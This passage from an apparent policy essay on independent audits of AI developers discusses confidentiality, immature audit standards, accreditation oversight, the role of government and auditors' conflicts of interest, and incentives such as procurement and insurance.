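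Leaks seem a more manageable problem. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers. An AI developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, while the rest might work from summaries. This arrangement protects the developer better than sending files to an auditor's office, but the public must trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence, as with METR's redacted report.

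The hardest objection is that standards are immature. Brundage and colleagues warn that without meaningful standards, audits could become box-ticking exercises. They would let auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking those the company prefers. They also want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could remove careless or compromised auditors, but it would not resolve Cotra's objection that nobody yet has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. For now, auditors can more confidently check whether a company ran the tests it promised than whether passing them shows that a model is safe.

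Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the auditing while governments set minimum standards and punish negligence. They doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists to do it themselves or keep up with the industry, and CAISI's small budget and repeated changes of director support that doubt. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system. They know the practical difficulties well, but their interest in the outcome is a reason to want the government's role to be more than a formality.

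Companies also need a reason to accept audits that may embarrass them. Governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, and insurers could offer better terms to customers who use audited models. Neither measure would need a new law like the one California considered, but a developer could still decline an audit if it was willing to lose those sales.
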